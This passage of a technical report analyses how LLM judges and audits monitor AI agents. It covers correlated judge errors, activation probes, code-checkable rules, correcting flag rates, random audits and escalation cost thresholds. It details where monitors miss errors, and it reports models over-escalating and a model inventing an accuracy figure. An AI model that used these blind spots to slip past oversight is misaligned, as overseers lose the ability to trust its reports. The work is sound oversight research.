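The nine judges' majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, almost the same as the best single judge's 71.8%. Kohli estimates that a majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong about one time in eleven. On two other sets of sentences, the majority did worse than the best judge, but a company needs labelled examples to find out which judge is best.

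Many of the sentences were ambiguous, which could make the correlation look too high. If all nine judges reasonably took the minority human view, their answers would count as nine shared errors. But the same calculation for human annotators gave 5.8 effective votes, so ambiguity probably isn't the whole explanation.

Other studies also found correlated errors on different tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the errors of language-model judges were correlated with those of another kind of automatic judge, and that passing cases from one to the other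 gained little.

In Peng and colleagues' results on agents, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 shared on average only 16% of their errors on research reports and 21% on coding runs. But these judges made few errors, so even a modest overlap means a fair amount of correlation. If the percentages are the share of two judges' combined errors that both made, unrelated errors would overlap by only about 4% and 7%, and the reported overlaps imply a correlation of roughly 0.2 to 0.25. A second judge would therefore help more here than in Kohli's test, but less than one might expect from the low percentages.

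Agreement between accurate models can still be useful evidence. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of four models agreed on a wrong answer for about 2% of 198 science problems. In one chemistry problem, all four gave the energy in kilojoules per mole when the expected answer was per gram, so a vote could not have flagged the error.

Gorbett and colleagues' measurements suggest that a second judge's accuracy matters more than how much it differs from the first. They had 15 open-weight models assess the same true and false claims, then adjusted the models' thresholds to reduce a bias towards answering yes. On average, a pair of models both accepted a false claim 13.3% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the rate would have been 9.3%, so removing the correlation would have prevented less than a third of the shared errors. The rest occurred because each model was wrong so often.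 The claims were short and the models assessed them without reasoning, so the proportions may differ for agent runs.

### Detecting confident errors from internal activity

Sampling the same model several times and checking for disagreement also misses errors that the model repeats every time. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, measured this at the bank BNY on tasks such as answering finance questions and reading handwritten cheques. They sampled several answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. Depending on the dataset, the answers all meant the same thing for 39% to 99% of the questions the model got wrong, so checking for disagreement gave no warning of those errors.

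The researchers also used the probabilities that the model assigned to its own words, which some developers make available to customers. These probabilities helped in many of the cases where there was no disagreement, but no method was best everywhere. For GPT-5.4, the best method on each dataset had an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.81.

A company that runs its own model can also check its answers with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts whether an answer is correct from the numbers the model computes while writing it. Each layer of the model produces a long list of these numbers for each piece of text. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) trained probes on three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters as they answered questions about company filings. For each answer, Wang averaged the lists from a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, then trained the probe on these averages, using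 answers already marked right or wrong.

Wang called an answer confident if the model gave it in all eight repeats. Confident wrong answers made up 5% to 19% of all answers on FinQA, the larger of two test sets. Across both sets, the probes had an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.77 on confident answers. The best signal from the model's output, either its word probabilities or its own verdict on whether it was right, reached only 0.55 to 0.63.

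However, a probe on a copy of one model with random, untrained weights scored about 0.63 on all answers by picking up surface features of the text. Comparing the probes' scores with 0.5 therefore greatly overstates how much they gained from what the model had learned.

A bank might have staff review the 20% of answers that look most suspicious. For Qwen3 8B on FinQA, those answers would include 45% of all errors if selected using the probe, compared with 37% using the model's own verdict and 20% at random. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe did no better than a combination of signals from the model's output.

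Probes take very little compute to run, but they need labelled examples from the task. AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16 when a probe trained on one of Wang's test sets was used on the other, though both contain questions about company accounts. A bank that uses a commercial model through its developer's servers usually can't see the internal activity that probes read. Wang did not compare the probes with a separate judge that reads the filing and the answer, so it is unclear how many errors a probe would catch that a good judge would miss.

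Probes also make shared errors. When Gorbett and colleagues replaced the models' answers with probes, the share of false claims that both members of a pair accepted fell from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because the probes were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those in the models' answers. Pairing probes on models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell by less than a percentage point. With a second type of probe, that share rose slightly.

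### Which conditions code can settle

Ordinary code doesn't share a language model's misconceptions, which may be why rules and judges together caught 97% of the planted errors in Ghafouri's medical runs. The difficulty is deciding which conditions code should check. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, separates these conditions by whether someone has to interpret them. For example, code can test whether a company keeps its logs for 24 months, but not whether a disclosure is adequate.

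Many rules combine conditions that code can check with conditions that require judgement. In one of Rhodes's examples, a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can compare two dates to check whether the disclosure was on time, but deciding whether a conflict is material requires judgement. If a developer gives the whole rule to a judge, the company pays for a language model to compare two dates. Giving the whole rule to code is worse, because the system might approve any disclosure that mentions a conflict, and nobody will notice the violations it lets through.

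Rhodes tested whether language models could sort conditions into those suitable for code and those that need judgement. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus, labelled 832 conditions from sources such as the EU AI Act and the rules of a deployed credit agent. They agreed almost perfectly on obvious cases but often disagreed on regulations. On the credit agent's rules, they tended to make the more dangerous mistake of calling a condition suitable for code when it needed judgement. GPT-4o did this for 71% of the conditions that needed judgement, Opus for 29%, and a newer reasoning model for 92%. These percentages come from only 24 conditions, but all the models erred in the same direction.

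An agent's rules can look easier to check with code than they are. For example, the credit agent must not record a customer's consent unless the customer explicitly gave it. Code could easily read the consent field, but the agent fills in that field itself, so the check would only show what the agent recorded. Rhodes therefore allows code to rely only on records that the agent can't write.

All four models agreed that 41 of the credit agent's 73 conditions were suitable for code, but 7 of those needed judgement, so agreement was not a sufficient safeguard. Rhodes then had a model write the code for each condition and tested whether the code used only permitted records, responded to changes in them and gave the same result after harmless rewording. This approved 20 conditions. Dangerous mistakes, where a condition that needed judgement was approved for code, fell from 7 to 3, but correct approvals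 also halved, from 34 to 17. Precision rose only from 83% to 85%, so most of the apparent gain came from approving fewer conditions.

A bank that must apply thousands of externally written rules may not be able to avoid this problem easily. The refund desk has only eight rules, which a person can sort in an afternoon. Code can compare the refund with the amount the eligibility check authorised, since the tools write both records. The judge should assess whether the reply promises something that no tool confirmed.

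## Estimating how many errors a judge has missed

A company that has chosen its judge still doesn't know how many errors the judge misses, because those errors are in runs that nobody has a reason to open. The company does know the flag rate, the share of all runs that the judge flags. If it has also measured the judge's recall and false-alarm rate on runs with known labels, it can estimate the total number of errors and subtract the ones the judge caught.

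### Correcting the flag rate

Like a red-team score, the flag rate adds together caught errors and false alarms:

flag rate = *rb* + *f*(1 − *b*),

where *b* is the true share of faulty runs, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate.

Moving *f* to the left gives flag rate − *f* = *b*(*r* − *f*), and therefore

*b* = (flag rate − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

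Suppose the refund desk's judge flags 500 of 10,000 runs, or 5%, in a bad month. With a recall of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, the formula gives 3/58, so about 5.2% of the runs, or 517, are faulty. The judge catches 310 of these and misses 207, which is 2.1% of all runs. The other 190 flags are false alarms.

### How uncertain the estimate is

If the 60% comes from only 20 runs known to be faulty, of which the judge flagged 12, the true recall could be anywhere from 36% to 81%.

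| True recall | Faulty runs, of 10,000 | Errors missed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 36% | 881 | 563 |
| 60% | 517 | 207 |
| 81% | 380 | 73 |

The number of missed errors is far more uncertain than the total number of errors. If the judge's recall is lower than the company thinks, there are more errors than it estimated, and the judge misses a larger share of them.

The false-alarm rate is uncertain too. If the 2% comes from 2 flags on 100 correct runs, the true rate could be as high as 7%. At that rate we would expect about 700 false alarms, more than the 500 flags the judge raised, and the formula would give a negative number of errors. Small mistakes in the false-alarm rate matter most when errors are rare. In a normal month, when 1% of runs are faulty, the judge flags 2.58% of all runs. The correction gives the correct 1% if the company uses the true false-alarm rate of 2%, but it gives 0.1% if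 the company uses 2.5% and 1.8% if it uses 1.5%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that allows for all of this at once. Let *F* be the flag rate on *n* runs, and suppose the company measured recall on *m*₁ faulty runs and the false-alarm rate on *m*₀ correct ones. The standard error of the estimate is approximately

√[ *F*(1 − *F*)/*n* + (1 − *b*)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + *b*²*r*(1 − *r*)/*m*₁ ] / (*r* − *f*),

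and the 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side. For small samples, the method also adds one flagged and one unflagged run to each labelled group, makes a similar adjustment to the flag rate, and shifts the centre slightly. It cuts off anything below 0% or above 100%. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, these intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw rate almost never did, except where the judge's two kinds of mistakes happened to cancel.

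The next table applies the method to the 500 flags in 10,000 runs.

| Known faulty runs | Known correct runs | 95% interval for the share of faulty runs |
|---|---|---:|
| 20 (12 flagged) | 100 (2 flagged) | 0% to 9.6% |
| 200 (120 flagged) | 100 (2 flagged) | 0% to 9.1% |
| 20 (12 flagged) | 1,000 (20 flagged) | 3.1% to 8.0% |
| 200 (120 flagged) | 1,000 (20 flagged) | 3.3% to 6.8% |

Finding ten times as many faulty runs barely helps if the company has only 100 labeled correct ones. About 95% of all runs are correct, so a small mistake in the estimated false-alarm rate affects many runs. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for dividing a fixed number of labels between correct and faulty runs to estimate the total error rate. In this case, it recommends about four correct runs for each faulty one. If the company mainly wants to know how many errors the judge missed, recall matters more, and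 the best ratio is closer to two to one.

A reviewer would have to read nearly 400 random runs to find 20 faulty ones. Planting errors takes less work, but it can badly distort the estimate. Mohammadi's judge caught 88% of the planted early stops and 46% of the natural ones. With the same flag rate and false-alarm rate as above, a recall of 88% implies 42 missed errors in 10,000 runs, and a recall of 46% implies 368. A company that measures recall on planted errors will therefore probably underestimate how many errors its judge has missed.

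### When the correction breaks down

If the judge's recall equals its false-alarm rate, it does no better than chance and the formula divides by zero. It flags the same share of runs however many are faulty, so its flag rate can't be used to estimate how many are. This happens when a judge checks for skipped eligibility checks but sees only the agent's reply.

A judge slightly better than chance is more dangerous than one at chance, because the formula still gives an estimate. The small judge in Im's study flagged 7.7% of the runs that failed the database check and 1.5% of those that passed, a difference of 6.3 percentage points. If its flag rate rose by one percentage point by chance, the estimated error rate would rise by 16 points. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends always reporting this difference between recall and the false-alarm rate,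 with its own interval, and making weaker claims when the difference is small.

The correction also fails for a gate that never flags anything, like the one on the ordering agent in *Catching One in Five*. Its flag rate, recall and false-alarm rate are all zero, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. But if the company had good evidence that its judge catches 60% of errors, no flags in 10,000 runs would be a strong sign that errors were rare.

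Corrected estimates sometimes fall below zero in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) uses a judge to check whether recommended products and films exist in a catalogue. For the film data, one of the judge's two error rates was estimated from only 3 labelled items, and three of the four corrected figures were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used a classifier to find similar comments in reviews of scientific papers, sets negative estimates to zero and gives an interval calculated by redrawing the papers and the classifier's error rates 10,000 times. A company should also report an interval, because a corrected estimate of zero on its own suggests that there are no errors when there may only have been too few labels.

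### Why a judge's error rates may not hold for another agent

The Rogan–Gladen correction remains valid when the share of faulty runs changes, as long as the judge's recall and false-alarm rate stay the same. Under that condition, a company could measure both rates in January and still use them in June. The rates may not hold for a different agent.

Fiedler tested this with two models that answered exam questions, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and two judges that marked the answers. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen. But when both models' scores were corrected with error rates from a single set of labelled answers, Gemma appeared to be 33 points less accurate with one judge and 22 points less accurate with the other. Both intervals excluded zero, so the corrected scores showed a statistically significant lead for the wrong model. The raw verdicts also favoured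 Qwen, but by only 13 and 12 points.

The judges were much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. The correction depends on two rates, and for one judge the gap between them was 0.38 for Qwen and only 0.09 for Gemma. Measuring the rates separately for each model removed the false certainty but gave intervals over 90 points wide. In mathematics, where the judges performed more similarly on the two models, using the same correction for both still turned a near tie into a clear win for Qwen.

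Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2027), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, explain how this happens with agents even if the judge never learns which agent it is grading. A judge may do worse on long runs, or on runs with many tool calls, and some agents produce more of these than others. Let *r*₀ and *f*₀ be the rates from the labelled runs, and *r* and *f* the judge's real rates on the new agent. The corrected error rate is then wrong by

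[ *b*(*r* − *r*₀) + (1 − *b*)(*f* − *f*₀) ] / (*r*₀ − *f*₀).

Suppose the refund desk switches to an agent that takes more steps, and the judge's recall falls from 60% to 30%. If 5% of the new agent's runs are faulty, the judge flags 3.4% of all runs, and a company still using the old rates would estimate that only 2.4% are faulty. It would believe the judge was missing errors in about 1% of runs, when the true figure was 3.5%. If recall stayed at 60% but the false-alarm rate doubled to 4%, the company would estimate that 8.3% of runs were faulty.

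Ameur and colleagues cite some evidence of large changes like these, from an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench, the set of web-agent runs with expert labels. Three judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successful runs in the shortest third, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third, so they would have raised false alarms on at least half of the long successful runs. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun that analysis, and long tasks may also be harder to judge for other reasons.

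Changing the prompts that a model receives can have a similar effect. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) asked six models about films, cities and scientists that don't exist, using six styles of prompt. An automatic scorer had a high overall F1 score of 0.92, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across styles. Chance could explain much of that range, because there were only 48 responses per style. The reference labels also came from another language model. The small samples made the corrected estimates too imprecise to be useful. For example, the corrected difference between two styles was 3 percentage points, with an interval from −15 to +20.

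Developers could measure the judge's error rates separately for each kind of run, but this takes many labels. Ameur and colleagues simulated runs divided into 48 kinds by length, task and number of tool calls. With 600 labelled runs, only 21% of the new agent's runs were of a kind with enough labels to measure both error rates. Even with 4,800 labels, the corrected estimates were off by an average of 7.7 percentage points.

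### Auditing a random sample

Ameur and colleagues recommend having people audit a random sample of the new agent's own runs. The company must decide in advance how likely each run is to be audited. These probabilities can differ, but none can be zero.

For example, the refund desk could have people review all 500 flagged runs and a random 5% of the 9,500 that the judge passed. If they find 10 errors in those 475 passed runs, each one represents 20 among all the passed runs, so the judge missed about 200. With only 10 errors found, the true number could be from about 95 to 365. But the company doesn't need to know the judge's recall beforehand or assume that it is the same as last year's. If the reviewers also confirm that 310 of the flagged runs are faulty, the company can estimate that the judge caught 310 of about 510 errors, a recall of 61%.

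This design also differs from an audit of difficult cases because the probability of selecting each case is known. In Crayton's study, the scorer's precision for a neutral prompt was 67% in a sample weighted towards hard responses and 96% in a balanced sample. The company can correct for oversampling hard cases by giving them less weight, but not if reviewers simply picked whatever looked suspicious, because the selection probabilities are then unknown.

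Ameur and colleagues also use the judge's verdicts on the runs that nobody audits. A statistical model first predicts each run's chance of being faulty, *m*, from the judge's verdict and features such as length. Let φ be the probability of auditing the run. Let *R* be 1 if people audited it and 0 if not, and let *Y* be 1 if they found an error and 0 if not. The estimated error rate is the average over all runs of

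*m* + (*R*/φ)(*Y* − *m*).

Every run contributes its prediction to the estimate, and each audited run also contributes its prediction error, scaled up to represent similar runs that were not audited. On average, these corrections cancel any bias in the predictions. The estimate is therefore unbiased even if the judge is poor, though better predictions make it more precise.

The most efficient design is to audit each run with a probability proportional to √(*m*(1 − *m*)), where *m* is the run's chance of being faulty. Reviewers then audit the most uncertain runs most often. At the refund desk, a flagged run has a 62% chance of being faulty and a passed run about 2%, so reviewers should audit flagged runs about three times as often. However, in one simulation, auditing every run with the same probability increased the variance by only about 8% compared with the best design.

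The main simulation compared four agents. The Rogan–Gladen correction with shared error rates was off by up to 24.5 percentage points, and its intervals contained the true success rate 1.6% of the time instead of 95%. In 250 repetitions it never ranked the agents correctly. With random audits, the average error was about 2 points and the intervals contained the true rate 94% to 95% of the time.

These results come from simulated verdicts. Ameur and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet run the method with live language-model judges on real agents. The estimates should still be unbiased in that setting, because their unbiasedness doesn't depend on how the judge behaves. However, it requires reviewers to label the runs correctly, which is a more doubtful assumption.

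A company that checks the interval after every run and ends the audit once it looks good is more likely to stop when chance has made the results look better than they are. When Ameur and colleagues checked ordinary 95% intervals after each of 3,000 simulated runs, the intervals contained the true rate at every check in only 54% of repetitions. They offer a wider interval that remains valid however often the company checks it, provided that the agent doesn't change during the audit.

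### What the judge's verdicts save

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the simplest version of this idea. A judge reads every run, and people label a random sample. The company then adjusts the judge's overall flag rate by the difference between the error rate people found in the sample and the rate the judge flagged there. Suppose the judge flags 5% of 10,000 runs. In a random sample of 500, reviewers find 12 runs with errors that the judge passed and 9 correct runs that it flagged. The judge undercounted by 3 in 500, or 0.6 percentage points, so the corrected error rate is 5.6%.

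A later version, PPI++, first calculates the error rate from the human labels alone. It then adjusts that rate according to whether the judge flagged a larger or smaller share of runs in the labeled sample than overall. The adjustment is larger when the verdicts predict the labels well, so a useless judge barely changes the estimate.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. The difference can be large. The table applies their formulas to the refund desk's bad month, assuming a very large number of judge verdicts and the same number of randomly chosen human labels for every method.

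| Method | Variance compared with human labels alone |
|---|---:|
| Human labels alone | 1.00 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 1.88 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.81 |
| PPI++ | 0.65 |

If the refund desk labels a random sample of cases, it would do better to ignore its judge than to use the Rogan–Gladen correction, which magnifies sampling error by dividing by *r* − *f*. Lee and colleagues found the same for all seven judges they tested on people's preferences between chatbots, although the strongest judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, came closer to being useful. The correction is still useful when a company reuses labels from an earlier period with a different error rate, because prediction-powered inference would then be biased.

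Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for the number of human labels that a combined sample is worth:

effective labels = *L* / (1 − ρ²(1 − *L*/*N*)),

where *L* is the number of human labels, *N* the number of runs the judge reads, and ρ the correlation between its verdicts and the human labels. In Arawjo's simulations, a ρ² of 0.4 made the labels worth about 1.5 times as many, and a ρ² of 0.6 about 2.3 times. Below 0.2, the judge wasn't worth using for this purpose.

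The next table gives the value of 500 human labels in 10,000 runs at the refund desk.

| Share of runs faulty | Recall | False-alarm rate | ρ² | Effective labels |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5.2% | 60% | 2% | 0.35 | 746 |
| 1% | 60% | 2% | 0.13 | 572 |
| 1% | 85% | 2% | 0.25 | 654 |
| 1% | 60% | 0.1% | 0.51 | 973 |

The saving mostly disappears when errors are rare, because false alarms then outnumber the real errors the judge catches. Cutting false alarms helps more than raising recall, so a judge tuned to catch as many errors as possible may be a poor choice for estimating how many there are.

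Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each system in a comparison, and the paper's accompanying software does not work with fewer than 15. Those minimums are far too low for rare errors. If 1% of runs are faulty, a random sample of 30 will contain no faulty runs about three times in four. Developers also need to keep the labelled runs separate from any they use to improve the judge's prompt, or the judge will look more accurate on the sample than it is elsewhere.

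The correction is necessary even when agreement is high. In one of Arawjo's simulations, a judge with a kappa of 0.81 produced a statistically significant difference between two equally good systems about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

### Showing that errors are very rare

If people audit *n* random runs and find no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three. If the error rate is *b*, the chance of finding nothing in *n* runs is (1 − *b*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving gives a *b* of almost exactly 3/*n* when *n* is large. (The 3.6% limit for 100 clean runs in earlier sections is higher than 3% because it comes from a stricter two-sided interval.)

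To show that fewer than 1 run in 10,000 contains an error, a company needs to audit about 30,000 runs and find no errors. Jain and colleagues' experts took 2.4 minutes per audit, and at that pace the work would take 1,200 hours. If reviewers find one error, they need to audit about 47,000 runs in total. If they notice only a third of the errors they read, they need to audit 90,000 runs and find none. The agent also has to stay the same throughout, and many companies will have replaced theirs before they finish.

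A judge with known recall could greatly reduce the number of runs people have to review. Suppose a judge with 60% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate reads 50,000 runs. People would have to check only the 1,000 or so that it flags. If they find no errors, they can conclude with about 95% confidence that fewer than 1 run in 10,000 is faulty, because 3/(0.6 × 50,000) is 1 in 10,000.

But the result depends on an accurate estimate of recall. If that estimate comes from 12 catches in 20 known errors, a cautious company would use the lower limit of 36%, and would need about 83,000 runs and 1,700 reviews, which is still much less work than 30,000 audits. Measuring recall is the harder problem, because an agent this reliable makes very few errors. The company would probably have to use planted errors or errors from an older agent, and the judge may catch a smaller share of the current agent's errors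 than of those.

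## When the cost of checking is worth paying

A judge that misses 40% of errors can still save a company money, because it costs far less than paying people to check every run. Whether it saves money depends mostly on how much the company loses when an error gets through, but also on how often the agent is wrong and what a human review costs.

### The expected cost of each policy

A company with a judge pays to run it on every case and pays a person to review each case it flags. When the judge passes a faulty run, the company bears the loss. Let *c* be the cost of judging a run, *v* the cost of a human review and *L* the loss from a missed error. With *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false-alarm rate,

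expected cost per run = *c* + *v*[*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)] + *b*(1 − *r*)*L*.

The part in square brackets is the flag rate, and *f*(1 − *b*) is the share of runs that people review because of a false alarm. If people instead review every run and catch a share *q* of the errors, the cost per run is *v* + *b*(1 − *q*)*L*. With no checking, it is *bL*.

In this illustrative example, an agent issues 100,000 refunds a month and gets 1% of them wrong, losing $200 on each error. The judge costs $0.02 per run, catches 60% of the errors and flags 2% of correct runs. Each human review costs $4. Reviewers catch 90% of errors when they read every run, but we assume they resolve every flagged case correctly.

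| | No checking | Judge, then review of flags | Human review of everything |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Judging | $0 | $2,000 | $0 |
| Human review | $0 | $10,320 | $400,000 |
| Missed errors | $200,000 | $80,000 | $20,000 |
| Total | $200,000 | $92,320 | $420,000 |

The judge more than halves the total cost, even though $7,920 of the review budget goes to reviewing false alarms. Having humans review everything prevents the most errors but costs more than twice as much as doing nothing.

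This changes when errors are more expensive. The judge policy costs $12,320 plus 400*L*, and full human review costs $400,000 plus 100*L*. The two are equal when 300*L* = $387,680, so full review becomes cheaper above about $1,292 per error. In symbols, with *F* for the flag rate, the threshold is

*L* = [*v*(1 − *F*) − *c*] / [*b*(*q* − *r*)].

The numerator is what the judge saves per run in reviewers' time, and the denominator is how many more errors per run people would catch than the judge. By the same method, using the judge becomes cheaper than not checking once a missed error costs about $21.

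*DATUM* (2026), a paper on spatial reasoning with language models, uses nearly the same formula to compare automated methods as the cost of a missed error rises from 1 to 200 times the cost of a review. Full review is a flat line on its graph because the formula treats reviewers as perfect. With perfect reviewers, the refund threshold would fall to $969.

The threshold also depends heavily on the judge's recall. If the 60% recall was estimated from 12 catches in 20 known errors, the threshold could be anywhere from about $720 to $4,300. If human reviewers caught only a third of errors, whether or not the judge had flagged the run, the judge policy would cost $172,320 and the threshold would be about $2,900.

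### Routing transactions by size

A company can use different policies for refunds of different sizes. If an error costs roughly the amount of the refund, the company can compare the policies separately at each size. The table uses the same 100,000 refunds and 1% error rate.

| Loss per error | No checking | Judge, then review of flags | Human review of everything |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $10 | $10,000 | $16,320 | $401,000 |
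| $200 | $200,000 | $92,320 | $420,000 |
| $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $412,320 | $500,000 |
| $5,000 | $5,000,000 | $2,012,320 | $900,000 |

Suppose 96,000 of the refunds are for $100 and 4,000 are for $2,600, which keeps the average at $200. Having the judge check all of them still costs $92,320. Having people check the 4,000 large refunds and the judge check the rest costs about $76,600.

The judge is still worth running on the large refunds. It would cost only $80, and if people missed 10% of the errors it passed, the total would fall to about $70,500. When the judge is used first, having people read the refunds it passes becomes worthwhile at about $1,080 per error, somewhat below $1,292.

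These calculations assume that the agent and the judge make mistakes at the same rates on large and small refunds. A company should check this, because large orders may involve more items or unusual terms. Dishonest customers might also learn to split a large claim into several small ones.

### When an agent should escalate a single case

If the company knows how likely a particular decision is to be right, it can apply the same reasoning to that decision alone. Let *p* be the probability that the agent is right. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*L*, and escalating costs *v*. Acting is cheaper when (1 − *p*)*L* < *v*, or

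*p* > 1 − *v*/*L*.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that this is the only threshold that minimises expected cost if the probabilities are accurate. When a review costs $4 and a mistake costs $200, the agent should act only if it is more than 98% likely to be right. When a mistake costs $10,000, the threshold rises to 99.96%.

If the agent overestimates its accuracy by 3 percentage points, it will act when it is only 95% likely to be right. Such a decision has an expected loss of $10, which the company could have avoided with a $4 review.

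*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) extends the rule to reviewers who make mistakes. If a share ε of cases is still wrong after review, the company should escalate only when *p* < 1 − ε − *v*/*L*. If ε is 1%, the threshold for a $200 loss falls from 98% to 97%, because a review prevents less of the expected loss.

#### How well models follow the rule

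DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models, including GPT-5-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, on records of human decisions about hotel bookings, loans, online comments and films. Each model made a prediction, such as whether a lender had approved an application, and then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate. The prompt usually included the accuracy of a simple statistical rule in similar cases.

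The researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. This threshold ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for two models, so those two would escalate most cases even if the stated accuracy were perfect. Size didn't predict the threshold. GPT-5-nano, which is smaller than GPT-5-mini, had a threshold of 91%.

The models also estimated their own accuracy poorly, overestimating it in 66% of the model and task conditions. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%, but its estimates for individual conditions ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

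In the next test, a wrong decision counted as four times as bad as escalating, so a model should act only when its accuracy is above 75%. The table shows how often two models made the better choice.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5 9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---:|---:|
| No mention of costs | 62% | 65% |
| States the cost ratio | 64% | 76% |
| More reasoning | 62% | 73% |
| Both | 79% | 87% |

Further training on worked examples of the calculation raised Qwen's score to almost 100%, even on the film task, which was not in the training data. But the prompt stated the accuracy, so the model only had to do the arithmetic. When the prompt omitted it, the trained model used a made-up figure. On two of the tasks, it then made the right choice 84% to 85% of the time overall, but only 48% to 68% of the time at the four-to-one ratio. Ordinary code can compare a probability with a threshold, so the hard part is getting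 an accurate probability for each case.

Companies can also get the costs wrong. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) built an escalation system for content moderation. They estimated the cost of a review from reviewers' time and hourly pay, and the cost of a mistake from the customers the company expected to lose. A review cost about 0.64 times as much as a mistake, so the system would trust any decision more than 36% likely to be right. But their cost formula counts every mistake twice, by charging for each one that gets through and crediting each one caught, which raises the threshold to 68%.

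### Deming's rule for inspecting all items or none

Manufacturers face the same choice when they receive parts from suppliers. The statistician W. Edwards Deming showed that, under certain conditions, they should inspect either every part or none. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains the rule. Suppose inspecting a part costs *k*₁, repairing a finished product that contains a bad part costs *k*₂, and a share *p* of parts are bad. Inspecting a part then saves *pk*₂ on average, so the manufacturer should inspect every part if *p* > *k*₁/*k*₂ and none if *p* is smaller.

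In one of Deming's examples, a television maker spent $0.30 to test each circuit, and a bad circuit cost $30 to replace later. The break-even rate was 1%, but only 0.015% of circuits were bad. By testing every circuit, the company wasted nearly $18 on each 60-circuit television. In another example, a department store could check a transaction for $0.25 and avoid a $500 correction. The break-even rate was 0.05% and the error rate was 0.1%, so the store should have checked every transaction.

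This is the escalation rule for a batch in which nothing distinguishes one item from another. At the refund desk, *k*₁/*k*₂ is $4/$200, or 2%, so with a 1% error rate the company should review nothing. A judge changes this by splitting the batch into flagged and passed runs. People should review all the flagged runs, because about 23% of them are faulty, and none of the passed runs, because only 0.4% are.

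Deming's conditions are hard to meet with an agent. His rule assumes that a final test reveals every bad part, but a wrongly approved refund may never be discovered. It also assumes a stable error rate. Papadakis, who worked in industrial inspection and studied manufacturing cases in 1985, stresses that no batches from an unstable process may reach the inspector. In several of those cases, the manufacturer never made the process stable enough to stop inspecting every part.

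An agent's error rate can change suddenly when its developer updates the model. Even when the rule favours no inspection, SPC for Excel recommends inspecting enough to confirm that the process is stable. A small random audit would do this for an agent.

### When a more sensitive judge is worth its false alarms

A company may also have to choose between two judges, one of which catches more errors but raises more false alarms. Liu derives a break-even condition for this choice from the experiment with credit memos. Suppose the more sensitive judge raises recall by Δ*r* and the false-alarm rate by Δ*f*. For each item it reads, it catches *b*Δ*r* more errors and raises (1 − *b*)Δ*f* more false alarms. It is worth using if

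cost of a missed error / cost of a false alarm > (Δ*f*/Δ*r*) × (1 − *b*)/*b*.

The answer depends heavily on the base rate because of the last fraction. The table lists Liu's break-even ratios for replacing a single reviewing agent with a team of three.

| Model | 37% faulty | 5% faulty | 1% faulty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 1.3 | 15 | 77 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 1.2 | 13 | 68 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.4 | 4 | 22 |

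In Liu's test set, where 37% of the items were faulty, the Haiku team was worth using even if a missed error was only half as bad as a false alarm. If 1% were faulty, a missed error would have to be at least 22 times as bad. These ratios are imprecise. With 2% of items faulty, the ratio for Qwen3.5 27B could be anywhere from 10 to 134.

A team can pass this test and still not be the best choice. Liu also compared the team with taking three answers from the single agent, using a 2% base rate and treating a missed error as 1 to 200 times as bad as a false alarm. The team was never the best option. A majority vote of the three answers was best when a missed error was less than roughly 15 to 55 times as bad as a false alarm, depending on the model. Above that threshold, it was better to flag any item that was flagged in at least one answer.

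The condition can favour a judge that looks bad by other measures. One example is the more sensitive version of the refund desk's judge, which had 85% recall, 10% false alarms and a precision of only 8%. People would review 10,750 runs a month instead of 2,580, but the total cost would fall from $92,320 to $75,000. The more sensitive version is worthwhile whenever an error costs more than about $131. This assumes that reviewers stay attentive when more than nine in ten flags are wrong, which is doubtful.

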